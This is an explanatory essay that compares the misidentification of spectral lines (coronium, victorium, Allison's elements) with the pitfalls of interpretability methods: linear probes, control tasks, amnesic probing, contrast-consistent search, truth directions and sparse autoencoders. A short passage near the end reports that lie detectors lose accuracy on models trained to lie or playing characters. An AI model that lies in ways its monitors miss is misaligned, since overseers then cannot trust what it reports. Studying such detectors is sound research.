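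Researchers next attributed the coronal lines to oxygen. One found a line that agreed with the red coronal line to within 0.01 nanometres, and another derived the green line from levels of the oxygen atom, one of which nobody had observed. In October 1933 The Harvard Crimson's *Menzel Discovers Content of Sun's Corona in Eclipse* announced that two scientists had "at last succeeded" in tracing three of the strongest lines to neutral oxygen. This was also wrong. Atoms have so many levels, and so many possible lines from the differences between them, that some will fall close to any line in the corona.

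The first real clue to the coronal lines came in February 1937, when the German astrophysicist Walter Grotrian wrote to Bengt Edlén, a Swedish physicist who measured the spectra of atoms that had lost many electrons. *The Identification of the Coronal Lines* (Edlén, 1945) prints the letter. Grotrian had noticed that two energy levels in iron that had lost nine electrons were 15,690 cm⁻¹ apart, while the red coronal line corresponded to 15,682 cm⁻¹. The gap between two levels in iron that had lost ten electrons matched an infrared coronal line. Both matches were within measurement error, but Grotrian was "very sceptical" that they were more than coincidences.

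Edlén found a way to test the idea on other lines. Atoms of different elements with the same number of electrons have similar energy levels, and the gaps between them grow smoothly as the nuclear charge increases. He took a series of atoms with thirteen electrons, starting from ordinary aluminium. The fourth root of the gap rises by nearly the same amount from one element to the next.

| Element | Electrons lost | Gap between levels (cm⁻¹) | Fourth root of two-thirds of the gap | Average rise per element since the row above |
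|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 5 | 2,210 | 6.195 | |
| Potassium | 6 | 3,131 | 6.759 | 0.564 |
| Calcium | 7 | 4,305 | 7.319 | 0.560 |
| Scandium | 8 | 5,759 | 7.871 | 0.552 |
| Iron | 13 | 18,852.5 (green coronal line) | 10.588 | 0.543 |
| Nickel | 15 | 27,762 (coronal line at 360.1 nm) | 11.664 | 0.538 |

Edlén had laboratory measurements only as far as scandium. If the rise from each element to the next had stayed at 0.552, iron's value would have been 7.871 + 5 × 0.552 = 10.631, which corresponds to a line at about 522 nanometres. The rise was shrinking slowly, so the true line had to lie at a somewhat longer wavelength, which fits the green line at 530.3 nanometres.

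An extrapolation over five elements could still have landed near the strongest coronal line by luck. Nickel was a much stricter test, because once Edlén had accepted the green line as iron's, he had to extrapolate only two elements further and could predict nickel's line precisely. The corona has a line at the predicted wavelength. Starting from the red line, he correctly predicted another nickel line in the same way. The nickel lines were also fainter than the iron ones, as expected if the Sun has about twenty times as much iron as nickel.

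Grotrian published his two matches in 1939. Edlén published his identifications in 1941 and a fuller account in 1943. In a commentary on *Discovery of the Sun's million-degree hot corona*, Alexander Russell (2018) argues that Edlén convinced scientists by explaining fifteen lines, which accounted for more than 97% of the corona's emission-line light. Earlier claims had usually covered a few lines and left the rest for later.

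Nobody had suspected such iron, mainly because of the temperature it required. For iron to remain without thirteen of its electrons, the corona has to be at a million degrees or more. The Sun's surface is at about 5,600 °C, and astronomers had no reason to expect the corona, which lies farther out, to be hotter. Other evidence had also suggested a very hot corona. For example, the coronal lines were unusually broad, as they would be if the atoms were moving very fast, but turbulence could also have broadened them.

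*The Cosmos in Your Pocket* and Edlén both compare coronium with nebulium. The green coronal line is forbidden, as nebulium's lines are, but its transition rate of about 60 per second is thousands of times higher. The greater difficulty for laboratories was producing the highly ionized iron that emits it, and as late as 1945 none had produced any of the coronal lines. *Coronium in the Laboratory* describes how physicists in Heidelberg eventually measured the green line with a laser. Astronomers now use these lines to study the corona, and *The 2023 Australian Total Solar Eclipse* (2025) reports tracing them out to six times the Sun's radius.

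### Victorium and the Allison effect

Some false elements came from laboratory samples. William Crookes, who had discovered thallium from one green line, announced another element in 1898. He called it monium, then renamed it victorium after Queen Victoria, who had recently knighted him. Oxford University Press reports that it was a mixture of gadolinium and terbium, two rare earths.

Crookes worked with the glow that solid rare earths give off when electrons hit them in a vacuum tube. A metal vapour in a flame consists of separate atoms, so each metal in a mixture produces its own lines. In a solid, neighbouring atoms affect the light an atom emits, and a trace of one rare earth in another can change the glow considerably. The bands Crookes saw were real, but he was wrong to assume that a distinctive glow must come from a single element.

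Purification is a less reliable check when a glow depends on two ingredients. Rubidium's lines kept getting stronger as Bunsen washed the potassium away, but this kind of glow can be strongest at some intermediate mixture and fade on either side, just as if a separate element had collected there. The direct test is to mix pure gadolinium and pure terbium and look for the supposed element's bands, but chemists first had to purify both.

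Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed to have detected elements 85 and 87 in 1931 and 1932, based on a signal that did not exist. A magnetic field rotates the polarisation of light passing through a liquid. Allison believed each substance responded after its own tiny delay and that the light of a flickering spark would dim slightly when he set his apparatus to match that delay. The observer moved a contact along a pair of wires and noted where the light looked dimmest.

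The reported dimming was at the limit of what anyone could see, and the observer usually knew where to expect it. Physicists who replaced the eye with instruments found none. The two elements Allison claimed to have found are so radioactive that the Earth contains almost none of either, yet his names for them, alabamine and virginium, stayed in textbook periodic tables for years. Other chemists could look for the cause of victorium's bands because anyone with Crookes's sample could photograph them. With Allison's method, they first needed to check whether an observer who did not know what was in the tube would find the same settings.

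### Helium and coronium in 1870

Early in 1870, the case for each of the two solar elements rested mainly on one bright line that nobody had satisfactorily explained.

| | Yellow line, D3 | Green coronal line |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | 1868 | 1869 |
| Where it appeared | Prominences, which were clearly hot gas | The corona, whose nature was in dispute |
| When astronomers could observe it | Any clear day | A few minutes of a total eclipse |
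| Position | Measured several times, and no known line there | Misplaced by 1.4 nm, onto a line of iron |
| Main alternative to a new element | Hydrogen in an unfamiliar state | Iron with its other lines missing |

Astronomers did not even agree that the corona belonged to the Sun. The Spectator's *The Sun's Corona*, published in May 1870, mentions theories that it belonged to the Moon or was an optical illusion, but favours swarms of meteors as the explanation. It rejects a solar atmosphere because gas piled so high under the Sun's gravity would exert enormous pressure at the bottom.

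The best argument that an astronomer could have told the cases of D3 and the green coronal line apart relies on hydrogen. D3 appeared with hydrogen's familiar red and blue lines, so conditions in prominences were evidently close enough to those in a laboratory for hydrogen to look normal. A known element producing D3 would probably have shown some of its other recognisable lines too. There was no such evidence of normal conditions in the corona, and its great height already suggested that it was unusual in some way. On this reasoning, D3 was more likely to come from a new substance and the green line from a known one in a strange state, and both inferences would have been correct.

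But the nebulae show that the argument is unreliable. In 1864 Huggins had seen an ordinary hydrogen line beside the green lines, which came from oxygen in a very strange state. Hydrogen is a poor guide because it has only one electron. A hydrogen atom that has lost it produces no lines, so hydrogen shows either its usual spectrum or none, and its usual lines reveal little about how many electrons the other elements have lost. Nobody could have known this in 1870, so an astronomer would probably have trusted the comparison too much.

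The other good test of the time, checking whether an element's other strong lines were also present, gave mixed results. Huggins rightly doubted nitrogen because its other strong lines were absent. Young doubted iron for the same reason but was wrong, because iron that has lost thirteen electrons does not give iron's usual lines. The periodic table would not have helped either. Mendeleev's first version, published in 1869, had no column for unreactive gases, so it showed no gap for helium.

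In 1870, astronomers had better evidence that D3 was unexplained than that the green line was, but the difference did not justify accepting helium as an element while rejecting coronium. The most useful thing an astronomer could have done with the instruments of the day was measure the green line's position accurately. That would have removed the match with iron and made coronium look even more like helium.

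## 2016 to 2024: linear probes and what their accuracy shows

Researchers train linear probes on labelled examples, much as Kirchhoff and Bunsen built their chart from salts of known composition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe reads the activations without changing the network.

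Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A probe on the raw image got 99% of the test photographs wrong. The error rate fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the end. A later layer can't contain more information about the photograph than the layers that feed it, so the network must have been rearranging the information until a weighted sum could extract it. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains everything in the picture but can't be read quickly enough to warn someone of the danger.

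In a smaller network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers even before training, when the weights were still random. The random weights had made the digits easier to classify, so an accurate probe did not prove that the network had learned anything about digits.

### Building a probe

To build a probe that tells true statements from false ones, a researcher collects statements labeled true or false, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. She usually records them at the last word or the full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement. She sets some statements aside for testing and uses the rest to find a direction that separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

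The usual way to find it is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here w·a is the score of the activations a along the direction w, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A computer adjusts w and b to make the probabilities of the correct labels as high as possible.

A simpler way is to average the activations of each class and subtract:

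w = (mean for true statements) − (mean for false statements)

The threshold can then be the score of the point halfway between the two means.

The two methods can give different directions. For example, in a model with two activations, truth might add 2 to the first and a longer sentence might add 4 to both. The mean is (4, 3) for the true statements below and (2, 3) for the false ones. The difference of means is (2, 0), and the halfway point, (3, 3), scores 6.

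| Statement | Activations | Difference of means: 2a₁, threshold 6 | Logistic regression: a₁ − a₂, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (2, 1) | 4, wrong | 1, right |
| True, long | (6, 5) | 12, right | 1, right |
| False, short | (0, 1) | 0, right | −1, right |
| False, long | (4, 5) | 8, wrong | −1, right |

Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out sentence length and classifies all four statements correctly. With weights of 2 and −2, for instance, it gives each true statement a probability of 0.88 and each false one 0.12. An unseen statement with activations (5, 4.5) gets 0.73, so the probe classifies it as true. The difference of means classifies only half the statements correctly, but it points exactly along the direction in which truth changes the activations.

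*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes this trade-off and corrects the difference of means for how activations vary together within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. They use the correction only when the test statements resemble the training statements, because activations for other statements may vary together differently.

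Neither method helps if the examples are badly chosen. Suppose the training set contains only the long true statement and the short false one. Both methods find the direction (6, 4), with a threshold of 30, and classify both training statements correctly. But the probe then classifies the long false statement as true, with a score of 44, and the short true statement as false, with a score of 16. It has mostly learned length, and testing it on set-aside statements from the same collection would not reveal this, because the true statements there would also be long.

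### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it might learn a task from its own training examples and use the activations only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far probes could do this. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech.

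For comparison they invented a control task. They gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could score well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

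| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. The control task shows that the largest one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Cutting that probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels, so choosing a linear probe does not fully prevent memorisation.

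Selectivity also changed how the layers of ELMo compared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on a version with an untrained network in place of those layers. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained version, but its control accuracy was much lower, at 65.2% compared with 75.7%. Individual words were harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe there probably relied more on something ELMo had learned about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggested thinking of probes as "craftspeople" instead of thermometers, since the result depends on what the probe can learn as well as on the representation it is given.

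A control task shows what a probe is able to do, which may differ from what it did on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as a sign that the source of the accuracy is unknown. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. That assumption seems too strong, because the probe has to read each word's identity from the activations.

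Random labels for words also don't control for other confounds, such as sentence length, so researchers have to design a control for each confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state, taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will produce the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

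### Readable and used

Even a selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the information that the probe reads.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information and watching what happened to the output. They studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. First they fitted a linear probe for a property. Then they subtracted from each list of activations the part that lay along the probe's direction:

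a′ = a − ((w·a) / (w·w)) × w

After this step, every input scores zero on that probe, so the probe is useless. But a new probe may find the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing anything from a model may harm it, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a figure this high because the word to be predicted was visible in this experiment.

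| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
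| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Removing information about the 45 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 82 percentage points, but removing random directions can account for about 38 of those points. The result for grammatical role is among the weakest, even though it looks the most dramatic. BERT has 768 activations for each word, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

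Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe read a property and how much removing that property mattered. They tested only six properties, which is too few to establish that no correlation exists. But the phrase boundaries alone are a good counterexample to the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can read.

Even that result depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word, but hardly at all when the word is visible.

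### How removal misleads

Removing a property from a model's activations relies on the probe having found the right direction. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can choose a wrong direction even under ideal conditions, when some activations encode only that property and would be enough for 100% accuracy.

Suppose a model has one activation for a person's gender and another for profession, and it predicts profession using only the second. A researcher fits a probe for gender, removes the direction the probe finds, and checks whether the profession predictions get worse.

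| Person | Activations | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, lawyer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, lawyer | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, teacher | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first activation and the sum of the two activations both separate women from men perfectly. With the first activation alone, the closest cases are only 1 unit from the boundary, while the sum puts all four people √2 (about 1.41) units from it. Logistic regression on cleanly separable data tends towards the widest gap, so the probe uses the sum. In the two closest cases, profession happens to correlate with gender, and the probe uses this correlation although it doesn't improve accuracy.

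After removal, the model has to guess the professions of the first and third people, so its accuracy falls. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender. Removing random directions for comparison doesn't prevent this mistake, because removing the probe's direction damages profession more than removing a random one typically would. The sign of the first activation also still reveals the gender of the other two people.

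Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real models. They trained classifiers on examples in which the unwanted property never varied, so they could not learn to use it. Repeatedly removing the property should therefore not have affected their accuracy. But whenever the data used for removal contained a correlation between the property and the task, a classifier that judged whether two sentences contradict each other became no more accurate than guessing. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

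Removal can also be incomplete. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a probe can often read a property at a later layer even after it was removed at an earlier one, as Elazar and colleagues had noticed. A drop in performance after removal is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the property, unless the researcher has ruled out correlated properties. If performance doesn't drop, this is convincing evidence that the model doesn't use the property only if the property stays removed.

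To remove a property from a network, researchers use one probe to find it and another of the same kind to check that it is gone. Bunsen had an easier task when he washed potassium out of his rubidium, because he could follow the spectral lines of both metals as he worked and did not depend on rubidium's lines to decide what to wash away.

### Truth without labels

Researchers hoped to use probes to test whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones even when its output is wrong. People can label only what they already know, so Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

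They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They record the activations for both and subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". This is meant to hide which word a text ends with. They then look for a direction and a threshold that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

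loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, since a probe could satisfy the first by always answering 0.5. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is only 0.0001.

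Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. A probe fitted only to product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which suggested that it had detected something more general than whether a review was favourable.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. In one model, this lowered the accuracy of the answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the result may show only that the model handled an unfamiliar format badly, not that it had knowledge it did not express. They did not test the method on lying because they had no suitable test.

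Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss does not single out truth at all. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, h, which is 1 or 0, and let the probe answer p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

which is the best possible. This works for whether the question mentions a cat just as well as for whether the answer is yes.

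The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still favour probes that track truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes were meant to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many separated the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The activations still represented the reviews' own sentiment, but less prominently. The method had found whatever differed most between the texts, which in the original experiments was often related to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair the method with a different normalisation step, since the original one removed only the most prominent difference.

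### Negation and common belief

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested contrast-consistent search on plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. The minimum is 50% because the researcher may swap the two answers afterwards. At the model's last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect "not", despite the subtraction meant to hide it.

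Labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a labelled probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier in 2023. After training on topics such as animals and cities, it correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of their negated versions, which is worse than guessing. A probe that responds to whether the words in a sentence belong together would behave this way, because "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together with or without "doesn't". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

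A wider range of training statements could correct this. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection is harder to answer. To label statements reliably, a researcher has to choose ones that nobody disputes, and these tend to be commonly believed, easy to check and written in the style of an encyclopedia. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore score as well as a probe for "true". The two probes would give different results on disputed questions, which people most want answered but which have no reliable labels.

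Even with perfect labels, a probe's accuracy would not be enough to show that a model represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. By reversing the uncle's advice, the investor makes accurate forecasts that depend entirely on what the uncle says but are not his opinions. A probe could extract the truth from a model in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for calling a pattern a representation of truth. The first, and the only one that probe accuracy bears on, is that the pattern carries information about truth. The system must also use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

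### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark responded to the negation problem with better data. They wrote simple statements from templates ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and added negated or reversed versions of many of them. They tested probes on topics and sentence forms absent from the training data. In the two larger of three LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

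Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a truth direction might only mark probable text, since language models learn to predict text. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on probable and improbable text that made no factual claims. These probes did well on datasets where truth and probability went together, but worse than chance on some where they did not. Probability alone therefore could not explain the success of the truth probes.

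To test for use, they added each probe's direction to the model's activations as it processed a false statement about a Spanish word, and checked whether it now labelled the statement true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as genuinely true ones. These are the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
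|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| The same, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their directions had very different effects. The earlier example with two activations suggests why. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to the short false statement at (0, 1) gives (2, 1), the position of the short true statement. Adding (1, −1) is enough for the logistic probe to classify the statement as true, but it gives (1, 0), which matches no true statement. A more accurate probe can therefore be less useful for finding what the model uses.

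The bottom row of the table is a problem for the whole approach. A direction derived from text without factual claims changed the model's answers nearly as much as the truth directions did, although its probe was a poor detector of truth overall. One possible reason is that truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark left the question open. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but not that it represents the property it is named for.

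They also accepted that testing on undisputed statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed two requirements in addition to accuracy and use. The probe should be coherent, so that it does not label both a statement and its negation true, and the same direction should work across different subjects.

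The confounds still mattered in later tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters who believe falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag those falsehoods reliably. Cooney and colleagues found that activation-based lie detectors also lost much of their accuracy on models trained to lie.

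## 2023 to 2026: features found without labels

A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe for it. Since 2023, researchers have also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search language models for features that nobody had specified, much as Kirchhoff and Bunsen came upon caesium's lines. They work out what each feature might stand for only afterwards.

The method relies on a conjecture called the superposition hypothesis. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron. It could instead give each concept a direction and let the directions overlap, which causes little confusion as long as any one piece of text involves only a few concepts. If models do this, the activations for a given word are a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and another network trained on enough examples might reconstruct the list.

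### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature values, z. The decoder turns the feature values back into an approximation of the activations, x̂:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and f sets most of the feature values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a large amount of text:

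loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared error penalises an inaccurate copy. The sum of the feature values, which are never negative, penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty. Some SAEs leave out the second penalty and keep only the k largest feature values.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations in that layer. An average of 80 to 320 features were active at a time, depending on the setting.

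Suppose a toy SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can reproduce them exactly by using 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or by using 2 of the third alone. The penalty is λ times the sum of the feature values, which is 2.8 with two features and 2 with one. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.28 and 0.2, so training favours the single feature.

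The SAE's loss doesn't depend on what the features mean or whether the model uses them. If the model stored two separate concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they often occurred together in the same proportion, the SAE could still learn one combined feature.

### How a feature gets its name

An SAE's features are numbered but come without descriptions. To describe a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 texts for each feature. They then gave the description to a language model along with 100 more texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out those that did. The feature's interpretability score is the share of texts the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

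Anthropic's first results, in 2023, came from a very small model with a single layer. Many features had short, clear descriptions, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic checked some of its interpretations by turning features up and down. Its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) notes that turning up the bridge feature made the model talk about the bridge.

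Other names have turned out to be too broad or wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it stood for some English words and not for the idea of a living room. Another feature, labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", recognised Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. William Crookes made a comparable mistake with thallium when he correctly reported a new green line but placed its source in the sulphur family.

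### Features in untrained models

A good interpretability score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. The copies could not produce sensible text, but in many settings their features scored about as well as those of the trained models.

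When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, however, the descriptions predicted the features' activity little better than guessing. Descriptions of a random network's features probably score well because the network still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one particular word, which is very easy to describe. Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network had shown something similar.

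Heap and colleagues did find that the features themselves differed. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, as abstract concepts would be, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The gap in interpretability scores was also larger in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. SAEs may well find things that larger models have learned, but the average interpretability score is poor evidence that they do.

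### Tests against known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations so that they could score SAEs against known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional activation space and added about 20 of them together to make each example. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the examples, setting each to the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at a time.

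They used explained variance to measure how well each SAE copied the activations. A score of 0 is what always guessing the average would get, and 1 is a perfect copy. To check whether the SAE had found the true features, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

In the more realistic of the two tests, the most common features appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

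The unequal frequencies go a long way towards explaining how a copy can be good when most features are missing. The frequencies were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the commonest 8% of features accounted for about

1 − 10^(−4.3 × 0.08) ≈ 0.55

or 55% of all the activity. An SAE that found only those features would already explain about half of the variance, and rough approximations could supply the rest.

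That explanation does not work for the simpler test, in which every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features there, but the other three SAEs recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200) and still explained about 67% of the variance. With so many directions to choose from, an SAE can apparently reconstruct its input fairly well from the wrong ones.

In one respect, features may be harder to recover in the test than in real models. The test had 20 active features for 100 activations, or one for every five, whereas an SAE with 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B has one for every fourteen, but nobody knows how many features Gemma itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features would be harder to recover because they are correlated, unlike the artificial ones. Either way, a good copy does not show that an SAE has found the right features.

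### Directions kept close to random

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately weakened ones. They started each feature in a random direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above throughout training. If SAEs do well on the usual tests by finding meaningful features, the weakened ones should have done much worse.

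| Test on Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test replaces some of one word's feature values with another word's. For example, replacing some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

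These results are less damning than they look, because features kept "near random" could still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions among 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Each feature could therefore move a long way towards a meaningful direction, and the encoder was also free to learn.

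When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions evidently matters for those two tests. It hardly mattered for the one-feature probe, which reached an accuracy of 0.70 with completely random directions, the same as with an ordinary SAE at that setting. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, just as astronomers had matched coronium to argon and oxygen. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail.

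### Features or plain probes

Even if some features are accidents, SAEs might make better detectors. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they picked the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on those instead of the raw activations.

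They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation examples. Adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods slightly lowered the average AUROC on new examples, although the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when there were few training examples, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

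The result depended considerably on what the SAE probes were compared with. SAE probes that used only the last word of a text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. When the probes could use every word and the ordinary methods still used only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary methods use every word too. An earlier Anthropic test had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, but it used a single dataset and a baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues considered weak.

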